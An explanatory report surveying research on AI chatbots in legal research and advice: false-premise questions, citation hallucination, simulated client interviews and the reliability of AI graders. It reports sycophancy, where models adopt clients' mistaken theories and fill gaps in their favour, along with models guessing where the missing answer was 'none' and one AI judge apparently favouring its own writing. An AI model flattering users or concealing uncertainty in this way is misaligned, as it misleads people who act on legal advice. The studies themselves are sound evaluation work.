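One of the GDPR questions was based on the false premise that the law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. Many systems explained this supposed requirement instead of correcting the question. The main test had only 13 false-premise questions, and GPT-5 with BM25 made no unsupported claims in answering them.

That result did not hold in a second set of 142 questions, written by a legal expert outside the team. Half were on each law, and 26 of the GDPR questions contained a false premise. GPT-5 with BM25 gave flawed answers to 30.8% of those 26, compared with 15.6% of the general research questions on the same law. For Llama-3.1-8B with BM25, the figures were 53.9% and 34.4%. Systems seem to have more trouble rejecting a wrong assumption than answering a sound question, although the samples are small.

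The new questions also changed the ranking at the top. For GPT-5 with BM25, the rate of flawed answers on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, while GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rates on both laws, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that their findings generalise. That is true of the Llama systems' weakness, but the best system in the first test was no longer the best in the second.

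They also sorted the questions in the main test by whether a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen might ask them. They conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging, which is true for the weaker models. With BM25, Llama-3.1-8B gave flawed answers to 26.2% of the experts' questions on the civil code and 80.0% of the citizens'. GPT-5 with BM25 did worse on the experts' questions, giving flawed answers to 11.7% of them and 2.9% of the citizens'.

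One likely reason is that the citizens' questions were simple and clearly worded. One, for example, was about the minimum age at which a child can consent to the processing of personal data. A strong model can find the rule and repeat it, whereas the experts' questions required more interpretation. Real members of the public may not ask such simple and clear questions.

### Does the cited case support the claim?

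The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the case exists. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

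A real case may still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must support the statement for the relevant place, date and court, and must still be good law. Demir notes that Charlotin's database contained 2,203 court matters on 19 October 2026, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

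Models can do much of this checking, but they are worse at catching claims that a decision doesn't address than claims it contradicts. In the New York test by Demir and Canbaz, models accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address and 4.3% of those it contradicted. For example, one decision upheld a conviction under a numbered section of the traffic law, and several models accepted the claim that the case was about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section does cover that offense, but the decision never mentions it, and the models had apparently added it from memory. The addition was harmless here, but the same error could lead a model to approve a citation because the legal statement is generally true, even if the cited judge never made it.

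Demir then tested what happens when the right authority is not available. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each with a citation whose description had been blanked out. A model had to pick the missing description from five real ones, or answer "none". In 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was right. Six language models still picked a description in many of these passages, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. These were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may do better.

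Scoring that never penalises a guess, like JEC-QA's, encourages models to guess instead of answering "none". In legal research, a wrong answer may end up in a court document, while an unnecessary "none" wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

Checking a model's choice with a second model can reduce errors. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Gemini alone chose a wrong description in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its choice only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right description was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Roughly one in seven of the descriptions that both models approved was still wrong (9.4% of all passages had a wrong approved description, and at most about 56% had a right one).

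Automatically checking whole documents also involves a tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real legal briefs and added false case summaries written by AI. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, working through the coding tool Claude Code, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

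Some of the false alarms come from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. CourtListener also does not show whether a judgment is still good law. A person without a subscription to a commercial database may therefore wrongly conclude that a real case was invented or that an overruled one is still good law.

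### Better than lawyers, and still often wrong

AI products beat lawyers at legal research in *VLAIR*, a study published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI. The study used 200 questions on US law, written with the help of six large law firms. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. So did lawyers from one US firm, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

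Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, gives the scores for each:

| | Accuracy | Sources | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal AI products, average | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% |

Overall, the four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Access to legal databases seems to have helped the legal products find better sources than ChatGPT did, but not reach more accurate conclusions.

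Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest legal research companies, did not take part in the test, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit AI tools built for large organisations. Vals allows any company to withdraw its product before publication, so the published scores may be higher than those of the legal AI market as a whole. The scores also cannot show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

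Lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer depended on context, judgement or comparing the laws of several places. One question asked whether California gives a buyer a remedy "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some treated it as a real estate question and some cited the wrong provisions. Scores on the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average than on the rest, though ChatGPT's were no lower.

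Vals reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. These margins imply that AI led by an average of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but its lead in the overall scores was between five and nine points. Vals may have calculated the margins on some other basis, and the overall scores are safer to rely on.

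An accuracy score of 80% is also an average of marks, not the share of answers that were correct. Markers gave each answer up to three points. A correct conclusion with minor errors or omissions earned two, and a correct conclusion with errors serious enough to cast doubt on the whole answer earned one. A product would average 2.4 points, or 80%, if 80% of its answers were sound and the rest were wrong, but also if 40% were sound and the other 60% had minor errors.

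The lawyers lost many marks because their answers were brief. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has power over nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer that left out the exceptions and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored at least 80%. But the lawyers received fewer zeros, which were given for wrong or missing answers. The AI products can therefore have a higher average score even though they fail completely more often, and a complete failure may matter more than a missing exception to someone about to act on a single answer.

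The questions were also easier to research than many real ones, because each specified which jurisdiction's law to search. RAG systems often fail when they have to work this out themselves. Magesh and colleagues looked for weaknesses, while Vals collected typical questions from law firms, so it is not surprising that the first study found serious problems and the second found that AI outperformed lawyers.

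Vals AI has since tested 25 models on 262 immigration law questions in its *Immigration Bench*, updated in October 2026. Experts listed the points that each answer should contain. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, covered 75.4% of the points on average, but covered every point on only 26.3% of the questions.

Models did much worse on recent rules than on older ones, and web search only partly made up for this. They covered 64.0% of the points about established immigration law but only 7.3% of those about rules from 2025 and 2026. With web search, the best model covered 43.1% of the points about recent rules. Vals says the remaining gap exists because much of this law is scattered across government departments' internal memos, immigration courts and lawyers' experience of how officials decide.

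Search also leaves gaps in local information. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* describes a November 2026 test by Vals and NextLadder Ventures of 23 models with web search on civil legal problems in six American states. The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a suitable local service, such as a legal aid office or a court help centre. Most gave a national directory instead, so users had to work out which listed services covered their area.

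## What changes when the person asking is not a lawyer?

Lawyers wrote most of the questions in these tests, so they had already picked out the facts that matter. Many people in court have nobody to do this for them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (June 2026), by Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School, reports that at least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million cases that reach US state courts each year. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

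In federal courts, which hear far fewer cases, 27% of civil cases from 2000 to 2019, including prisoners' petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. Without those petitions, the share averaged 10.7% from 2005 to 2022 and never rose above 12.1%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). It then rose from about 11.6% in fiscal year 2022 to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, as self-represented cases grew by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases with lawyers on both sides grew by 21%.

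The rise in self-representation followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) tested the writing style of complaints in two groups of cases where self-representation had grown especially fast. After allowing for how often the test flagged older complaints, it flagged 13.9% of the later ones as consistent with AI drafting. Across all federal civil cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, so about a third of the later self-represented filings are beyond what the old rate would have produced. The flagged complaints would account for less than half of that excess, although some people may ask a chatbot whether to sue and then write the complaint themselves, which the test would not detect.

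### Questions that experts have already tidied

Lou and Shin distinguish legal reasoning, which applies the law to a clear question, from lawyering, which includes turning a messy story into such a question. A benchmark score is therefore an upper bound on how well the model would serve someone who has to do the lawyering alone.

The argument that models do worse with questions from people without lawyers rests on two premises. The first is that these people write differently from lawyers, and the evidence for this is good. A 2011 survey by the Federal Judicial Center found that court papers from people without lawyers often left out material facts or buried them in a long narrative. Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022) had lay people and lawyers write up claims from the same facts for a mock online court, and retired judges who did not know the writers rated the lay people's claims lower overall.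 The second premise is that models do worse with text written this way. General research supports this, but little of it concerns law.

Lou and Shin also warn that the gap may widen as models improve. They cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to reason made them, on average, 24% worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. A model trained this way could score higher on exams while becoming more likely to guess at a fact that a tenant forgot to mention.

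To test the second premise in law, they altered 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXAM, the Zurich examination benchmark, in two ways. First they added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word, so that "legal" might become "lgal" or "lehal". Then they added irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery, either in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question or scattered between its sentences. They gave the altered questions to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, three small models that were already old in 2026.

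Typing errors lowered all three models' scores, and scene-setting details generally lowered them too. More errors did not always mean a lower score, and the models' ranking changed. With only 100 questions, however, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, which is too wide to tell how much each model lost or whether the changes in rank were real. Lou and Shin call the experiment a "primer" and do not draw firm conclusions from it.

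The altered questions are also unlike what a worried tenant would write. Few people misspell every second word or add descriptions of scenery to a question about a deposit. More importantly, the altered questions still contain every fact needed to answer them, which a real tenant's question may not.

### What people leave out

*LexPilot* (October 2026) directly measured how much people leave out when they describe a case. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates each read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes at a time, then described them from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered decisive. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. People may leave out less when they describe their own disputes, which they remember better.

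The researchers then gave three leading models accounts with decisive facts missing. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the replies included an explicit statement that information was missing. The models predicted the verdict anyway in 34.4% to 41.3% of replies.

Models do better when told to ask about missing facts, but still worse than when they have all the facts from the start. The main test used 432 Chinese judgments and measured how well a model's predictions agreed with the court's decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, scored 0.431 when it answered an incomplete account directly, 0.518 when it could ask up to three rounds of questions, and 0.646 when it had the complete account. Asking questions therefore closed about 40% of the gap between its scores on the incomplete and complete accounts.

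What the model asks also matters. In a separate comparison, Opus 5 scored 0.557 after questions that brought out the decisive facts, but 0.386 after questions that missed them, which was lower than its score with no questions. Perhaps the extra conversation made an incomplete account look complete.

### An interview with four kinds of client

*DLawBench* (June 2026) comes closer to a real consultation because its client can be mistaken as well as forgetful. It contains 461 court cases, 264 Chinese and 197 American. Twenty-five legal annotators matched the client's version of the facts in each case with the court's version, producing 5,532 pairs. In more than two-thirds of the pairs, the court had rejected or corrected the client's belief.

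In one case, a factory paid a worker named Huang 4,000 yuan to sign a settlement on the day Huang left hospital after an injury at work. Huang thinks the agreement is invalid because the factory pressured Huang to sign. The appeal court disagreed that it was invalid but cancelled it as grossly unfair. Huang had signed before any assessment of the disability and without knowing that the factory had applied the day before to have the injury officially recognised. A good adviser would have to find out the order of these events and then tell Huang that the agreement can be cancelled because it is grossly unfair, not because of pressure.

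The model under test starts its ten-turn interview with only Huang's opening statement. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the client, and does so four times for each case with the same facts but a different temperament:

- A cooperative client is organised and answers fully.
- A dependent client is anxious, wanders off the point and waits for guidance.
- A withdrawn client distrusts the lawyer and gives short or evasive answers.
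- An adversarial client is blunt and pushes a fixed view of the case.

Three AI judges then compare the conversation and the memo with the court record. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, which ranked first of 26 models, and for the best models from two other companies.

| What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary questions that the model asked | 0.576 | 0.399 | 0.355 |
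| Facts that the memo mentions | 0.837 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Facts that the memo treats as the court did | 0.583 | 0.518 | 0.531 |
| Legal issues that the memo deals with | 0.541 | 0.425 | 0.348 |
| Legal reasoning (average of the two rows above) | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.440 |
| Factual claims with support | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.873 |

A memo can earn partial credit, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.562 for legal reasoning does not mean that 56% of its memos were right. For example, a memo that mentioned Huang's settlement but called it invalid would get credit for mentioning it, but not for treating it as the court did.

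The score of 0.934 means that about 93% of the factual claims in GPT-5.5's memos, including inferences from the facts, had a basis in the conversation or the case file. The judges did not check citations of statutes or advice on strategy. A claim also counts as supported if the client said it, so a memo that repeats a client's mistake can score 1.

Models gathered less information from dependent and withdrawn clients than from cooperative ones, and reasoned worse as a result. Their performance fell much less with adversarial clients, probably because people who argue their case also reveal much of it. A withdrawn Huang might say "I signed on the day I left the hospital" but mention the factory's application only if the lawyer asks about documents. Most models ask too few such questions. The ten-turn limit doesn't fully explain this, since the models stopped after eight turns in two consultations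 that the researchers describe in detail, both of which went badly.

Legal experts agreed with the AI judges on 95.5% of a sample of 422 decisions, so the marking seems sound. It is less clear that the simulated clients behave like real ones. Real people change temperament during a conversation, and they can send a photograph of the contract, which this test does not allow.

### Adopting the client's theory

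Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can be hard to spot in legal advice because the model may use real law to support a theory it should have questioned.

One of the two detailed consultations in *DLawBench* shows how this happens. A dependent client claimed that an employer had underpaid a bonus by treating the client as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked three-quarters of the necessary questions, and its memo covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But the memo treated only 10% of the facts as the court had, and it addressed none of the legal issues. The model accepted that the employer owed the money and went on to discuss deadlines and evidence. It should first have asked whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, because that was the main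 weakness in the claim.

In the other consultation, a withdrawn client complained that an online report of suspected abuse had violated a child's privacy, but avoided questions about the photograph in it. Kimi-K2.6 built its theory by filling the gaps in the client's favour. Its memo stated that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the abuse allegation was false. The court record instead indicated that the photograph was masked, that the post gave no clear identifying details and that it was meant to protect the child.

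These examples were selected, but the table gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. GPT-5.5 mentioned 83.7% of the facts and treated 58.3% of all the facts as the court did, so it mishandled about 30% of those it mentioned (0.254/0.837). Some of those errors will have had other causes.

The choice of cases also makes agreement look worse than it would be in everyday use. Annotators deliberately chose clients whose position the court had at least partly rejected, whereas many people who consult a chatbot are right. Some of the rejected positions were also legally plausible. One American client believes that a restraining order gave her a constitutional right to have the police enforce it. A federal appeals court had ruled in her favour, so a lawyer who took her theory seriously before the Supreme Court rejected it would not have been sycophantic.

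Some members of the public ask chatbots to agree with them. JUSTICE describes a person in its UK survey who set out a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot shared that assessment. Others wanted comfort as well as legal advice. JUSTICE cites evidence that chatbots made to be warm and friendly are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, so someone who asks for both may get less reliable advice.

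### Can lay people tell good advice from bad?

Chatbots now give legal advice more readily than they used to. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) took 65 cases in which US courts had found that someone practised law without a licence. They rewrote each case as a first-person story with requests for help and gave the stories to 23 models from 2023 to 2026. By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the 26,910 responses contained advice that only a lawyer may give. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, gave far more of this advice than Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025.

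Four lawyers then reviewed 40 of the conversations. Their main complaint was that the AI failed to ask for essential facts, rather than that it invented citations. In immigration cases, some of the steps it suggested could have brought a migrant to the attention of deportation officials. Forty conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but lay readers almost never detect this kind of error.

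Users also find the advice convincing. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), 100 people in the UK read short answers to 18 legal questions, half written by lawyers and half by GPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who did not know the source gave GPT-4o an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. Those who knew it rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a repeat with 78 people who did not know the source, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82.

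A third group of 110 people tried to tell the sources apart. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, so the ratings do not show that people preferred wrong answers. In one example, someone said their father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer said the ticket was presumably issued under a different statute, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader who does not know the statutes might miss the possible mistake, because GPT-4o's answer would look like the better match for the question.

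The lawyers in this experiment had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which they would rarely do for a client. GPT-4o has also since been replaced. The larger limitation is that people who feel confident about advice may not follow it.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a trial from November 2026 that measured what people did after getting advice, though not legal advice. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody (572 people took part, including the human advisers). People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This is only partly reassuring for legal questions, because people have their own views about giving to charity, while someone who asks for a filing deadline usually has no view of their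 own to fall back on.

### Better than no advice?

All these tests compare chatbots with a lawyer or a court. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, so for them it may be fairer to compare chatbots with guesswork, a web search or giving up. The tenant in Long Beach, for example, had already lost her eviction case when she turned to AI.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose 100 tenants have good claims to their deposits, and 30 of them would recover the money with no advice. Suppose also that 60% of those who get a right answer from a chatbot recover it, but only 10% of those who get a wrong one. If the chatbot is right for a share *x* of the tenants, the number who recover their money is

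100 × (0.6*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)),

which is more than 30 whenever *x* is above 0.4. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would still help 35 tenants, five more than no advice, although no lawyer could practise with that record. But if a right answer raised the chance of success only to 40%, the chatbot would have to be right two-thirds of the time just to break even.

The sum also leaves out people with bad claims. Without advice, many of them would drop the matter and be little worse off. A chatbot that agrees with them may lead them to spend months and court fees on a case they were bound to lose, and their opponents have to pay lawyers to respond.

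Little of the available evidence measures the difference directly. Escher and colleagues say it is unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help, and cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. But the AI may not be the cause. Cohen-Sasson found that the complaints flagged as AI-drafted came disproportionately from first-time filers, who might have done worse anyway. Some may also have had weak cases they would never have filed without a chatbot.

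*Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a tenant who came to a law clinic at the University of Sussex with nine legal grounds for her claim, apparently with AI's help. The problems she had identified were real, but some of the advice was incomplete or subtly wrong. She arrived better prepared than someone who had no idea of their rights. The clinic could also correct the mistakes, which would have gone uncorrected if she had relied on the chatbot alone.

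No one seems to have published the kind of trial needed to settle the question. Researchers would have to give some people with real disputes access to a chatbot, leave others with whatever help they could find, and compare what happened to their claims.

The argument that users have no alternative also fits some of them better than others. In JUSTICE's survey, people who had used a chatbot for a dispute used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and they were somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. They were also younger and more likely to be male and in work. Many of the people with the least access to advice were not using chatbots.

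## Can open-ended legal answers be graded fairly?

Written legal advice has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice question. Two good letters advising the same tenant may have almost no sentences in common, and they may recommend different steps where the law is unsettled. A grader has to read and judge each answer, so the score depends on the grader as well as on the model.

Human grading is slow and expensive. Manrique and colleagues' Colombian test produced 11,055 written answers, far too many for their experts to mark. Most of the newer tests therefore use AI judges, such as DLawBench's panel of three, so their results are only as reliable as those judges' marks.

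### How LexRubric scores an answer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, break the grading of Chinese legal answers into yes-or-no checks. Their benchmark has 649 questions, of which 473 come from real requests for advice and 176 are in the style of the judicial examination. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for them, an average of 22 for each consultation question and 10 for each examination question. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The positive ones describe what a good answer contains, and the negative ones describe mistakes. An AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is then

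(points for every criterion the answer meets) / (points for all the positive criteria).

In one consultation, a friend called Zeng, who had feelings for the user, sent the user money over several months and is now suing to get it back as a loan. The user wants to know Zeng's chances and how to defend the case. These are five of the criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Concludes that Zeng is unlikely to win in full | 6 |
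| Cites the Supreme People's Court's rule on private loans and explains that transfer records alone do not prove a loan | 7 |
| Names at least three facts that help the user | 6 |
| Treats the money as a loan without questioning this | −8 |
| Advises the user to admit the loan in return for lower interest or payment by instalments | −6 |

An answer that meets the first and third criteria but also advises the user to admit the loan scores (6 + 6 − 6)/19, or about 32%, on these five criteria. Without the bad advice it would score 63%. Because the score is a sum, an answer that met all three positive criteria and gave the same bad advice would still score 68%, although a user who followed it would probably lose the case.

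Yes-or-no checks also leave room for judgement. Another question asks whether two men who produced and posted counterfeit cigarettes were guilty of illegally making trademark labels. One model correctly answered that they were not, and added that their conduct was closer to selling counterfeit goods or counterfeiting a trademark. One criterion, worth 7 of the question's 38 points, required the answer to point out that the men might be suspected of one of those crimes. The AI judge withheld those points because the answer had not said so directly, and the answer scored 82%. A more lenient grader could reasonably have given it 100%.

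To test the AI judge, three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the AI judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79.4% of the criteria, so they would disagree on four or five criteria in a typical consultation answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so some of these disagreements may be ones that any two graders would have.

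### Changing the AI judge

Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the marking with three other AI judges. The table gives overall percentage scores for seven of the 18 models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Judge: Qwen3.6-27B | Judge: GLM-5.1 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 | Judge: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 (1) | 73.2 (2) | 67.8 (1) | 72.3 (1) |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 75.1 (2) | 73.6 (1) | 66.4 (2) | 71.9 (2) |
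| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 (6) | 66.1 (6) | 60.2 (6) | 68.5 (5) |
| LegalOne-8B | 65.1 (8) | 64.0 (8) | 55.5 (8) | 63.8 (8) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0 (12) | 56.3 (12) | 49.0 (12) | 58.3 (12) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 (13) | 55.7 (13) | 46.6 (13) | 57.0 (13) |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 (14) | 53.1 (14) | 46.6 (14) | 54.7 (14) |

Changing the judge moved no model by more than one place in the ranking, and only models with similar scores changed places. But the scores were between 6 and 13 points lower with Kimi K2.6 as the judge than with Qwen3.6-27B. If a law firm used only models that scored at least 60%, DeepSeek-V3.2 would qualify under one judge and fail under the other three.

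Kimi K2.6 took fewer points off its own answers than off those of any other leading model, which may reflect a slight bias towards its own writing. It did not favour its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, in the same way.

### Consultation and examination scores

Of the 14 leading models, 12 did better on the examination questions than on the consultations. Kimi K2.6 scored 81.6% on the examination questions and 72.8% on the consultations, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 71.0% and 56.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the consultations, scoring 66.7% and 70.1%, and ranked eleventh for examinations but fifth for consultations.

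The researchers suggest that consultations are harder than examination questions because users' accounts are longer and more varied, and because the model has to work out what the user wants. Length can't be the reason, since the examination questions are longer on average in the researchers' own figures. The marking may also explain part of the gap, because consultation questions have more than twice as many criteria, including 489 of the 500 criteria on ethics and safety, where several models scored badly.

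LegalOne-8B scored nine points more than GPT-5.2 on LexRubric, though it came far behind GPT-5.2 in DLawBench's interviews. A plausible reason is that LexRubric supplies the whole account at the start rather than through an interview. GPT-5.2 also scored only 38% for legal accuracy, where many criteria require a particular article of Chinese law. The choice of AI judge does not explain the result, because GPT-5.2 ranked fourteenth even when GPT-5 did the marking. The two lead researchers on LexRubric also helped to develop LegalOne, so an independent repeat would be useful.

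### How far do human graders agree?

Human graders disagree with each other, so it would be unfair to expect AI judges to match their marks perfectly. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a marking guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, meaning that roughly 58% of the variation in marks came from differences between the essays and the rest from the graders. The average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96.

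The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* graders, each with reliability *r*, is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for the average mark of 17 professors, which matches the study's result, and 0.81 for the average of three. A single professor's marks have a reliability of 0.58, so even a flawless grader would correlate with them at only about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58).

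In a German mock examination, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 answers. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that runs to 18. Two graders picked at random would usually differ by less. Marking schemes help graders agree. In another German examination, the spread was 5.25 points without one and 2.94 with one. Nagl cites evidence that graders give higher marks to longer answers and more legible handwriting.

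*BenGER* (2026), a German benchmark that Nagl helped to create, compared an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with three reviewers who marked without seeing each other's grades. The judge's marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.63, so by the formula above a flawless grader would have reached about 0.91, which makes the AI judge useful but clearly not flawless. Its marks typically missed the reviewers' average by 2.7 grade points, but errors in the two directions almost cancelled out across the set, so an average over many answers can be accurate even when the individual marks are not.

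The result was worse for answers written by models, which are the ones a benchmark has to grade. A stricter test measured whether the AI judge agreed with the expert who had set the question closely enough to replace a human reviewer. The judge scored 0.60 on answers written by people, above the 0.5 needed to pass, but 0.00 on answers written by models. One possible reason is that models write fluently even when their reasoning is poor, which gives a grader fewer outward signs of quality.

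### A Polish committee and a generous AI judge

Poland's National Board of Appeal decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they must score at least 50 out of 100 and make no fundamental error. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the examination. They submitted the models' judgments to the official committee and to GPT-4o, which was also given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

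| Model | Committee: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) | Committee: legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found fundamental errors in all three judgments, so they would have failed regardless of their total marks. The judgments cited articles of law that do not exist or do not apply, and the one by GPT-4.1 addressed a problem that the facts did not raise. GPT-4o missed most of these errors when grading. Its marks for style were similar to the committee's, but there was little to dispute there. Even the committee found the judgments convincing at first.

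Karp and colleagues conclude that using AI to grade legal work without a human check is "premature and potentially hazardous". They argue that the aim in law is to be correct every time rather than on average.

The committee marked only three texts and knew that AI had written them, which may have lowered its marks. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it had to award up to 30 points for a broad quality such as the use of legal provisions, which is much vaguer than a yes-or-no check. These limits make it unwise to assume that today's AI judges inflate marks by 50 points or more. GPT-4o still graded poorly, since it was given the correct analysis but awarded 28 out of 30 for provisions that the committee considered worthless.

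### One strict examiner in Thailand

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered three essay questions alongside 42 law students and practitioners, and the examiners did not know that any models were taking part. Three examiners and 26 AI judges then marked the same 15 essays, all using the official marking rules and a reference solution.

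The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three examiners reached 0.36, and a panel of three leading AI judges reached 0.77. But on two of the three questions, both groups reached 0.75. The difference came entirely from the other question, which was about a company director's authority.

Three of the essays on that question reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The official rules allow 7 or 8 points for a right answer with good reasoning and at most 1 for a right answer with unusable reasoning, but they do not specify which applies when the decisive provision is missing. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 marked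 the essays much as the two generous examiners did, three fell in between, and one came close to the strict examiner's marks.

The study used only 15 essays, so the examiners' true level of agreement is very uncertain. But it shows why agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. If the strict examiner's view was the better one, adding more AI judges would only have outvoted it. There are also good reasons to take that view of legal advice, because a reader who gets the right conclusion without the exception behind it cannot tell when the conclusion no longer holds.

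### Sixteen law professors

The most favourable result comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas et al., 2026). Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask, and short answers to them. Two Google systems answered the same questions. According to ThePrint, these were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which drew on the casebook that all the professors teach from. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

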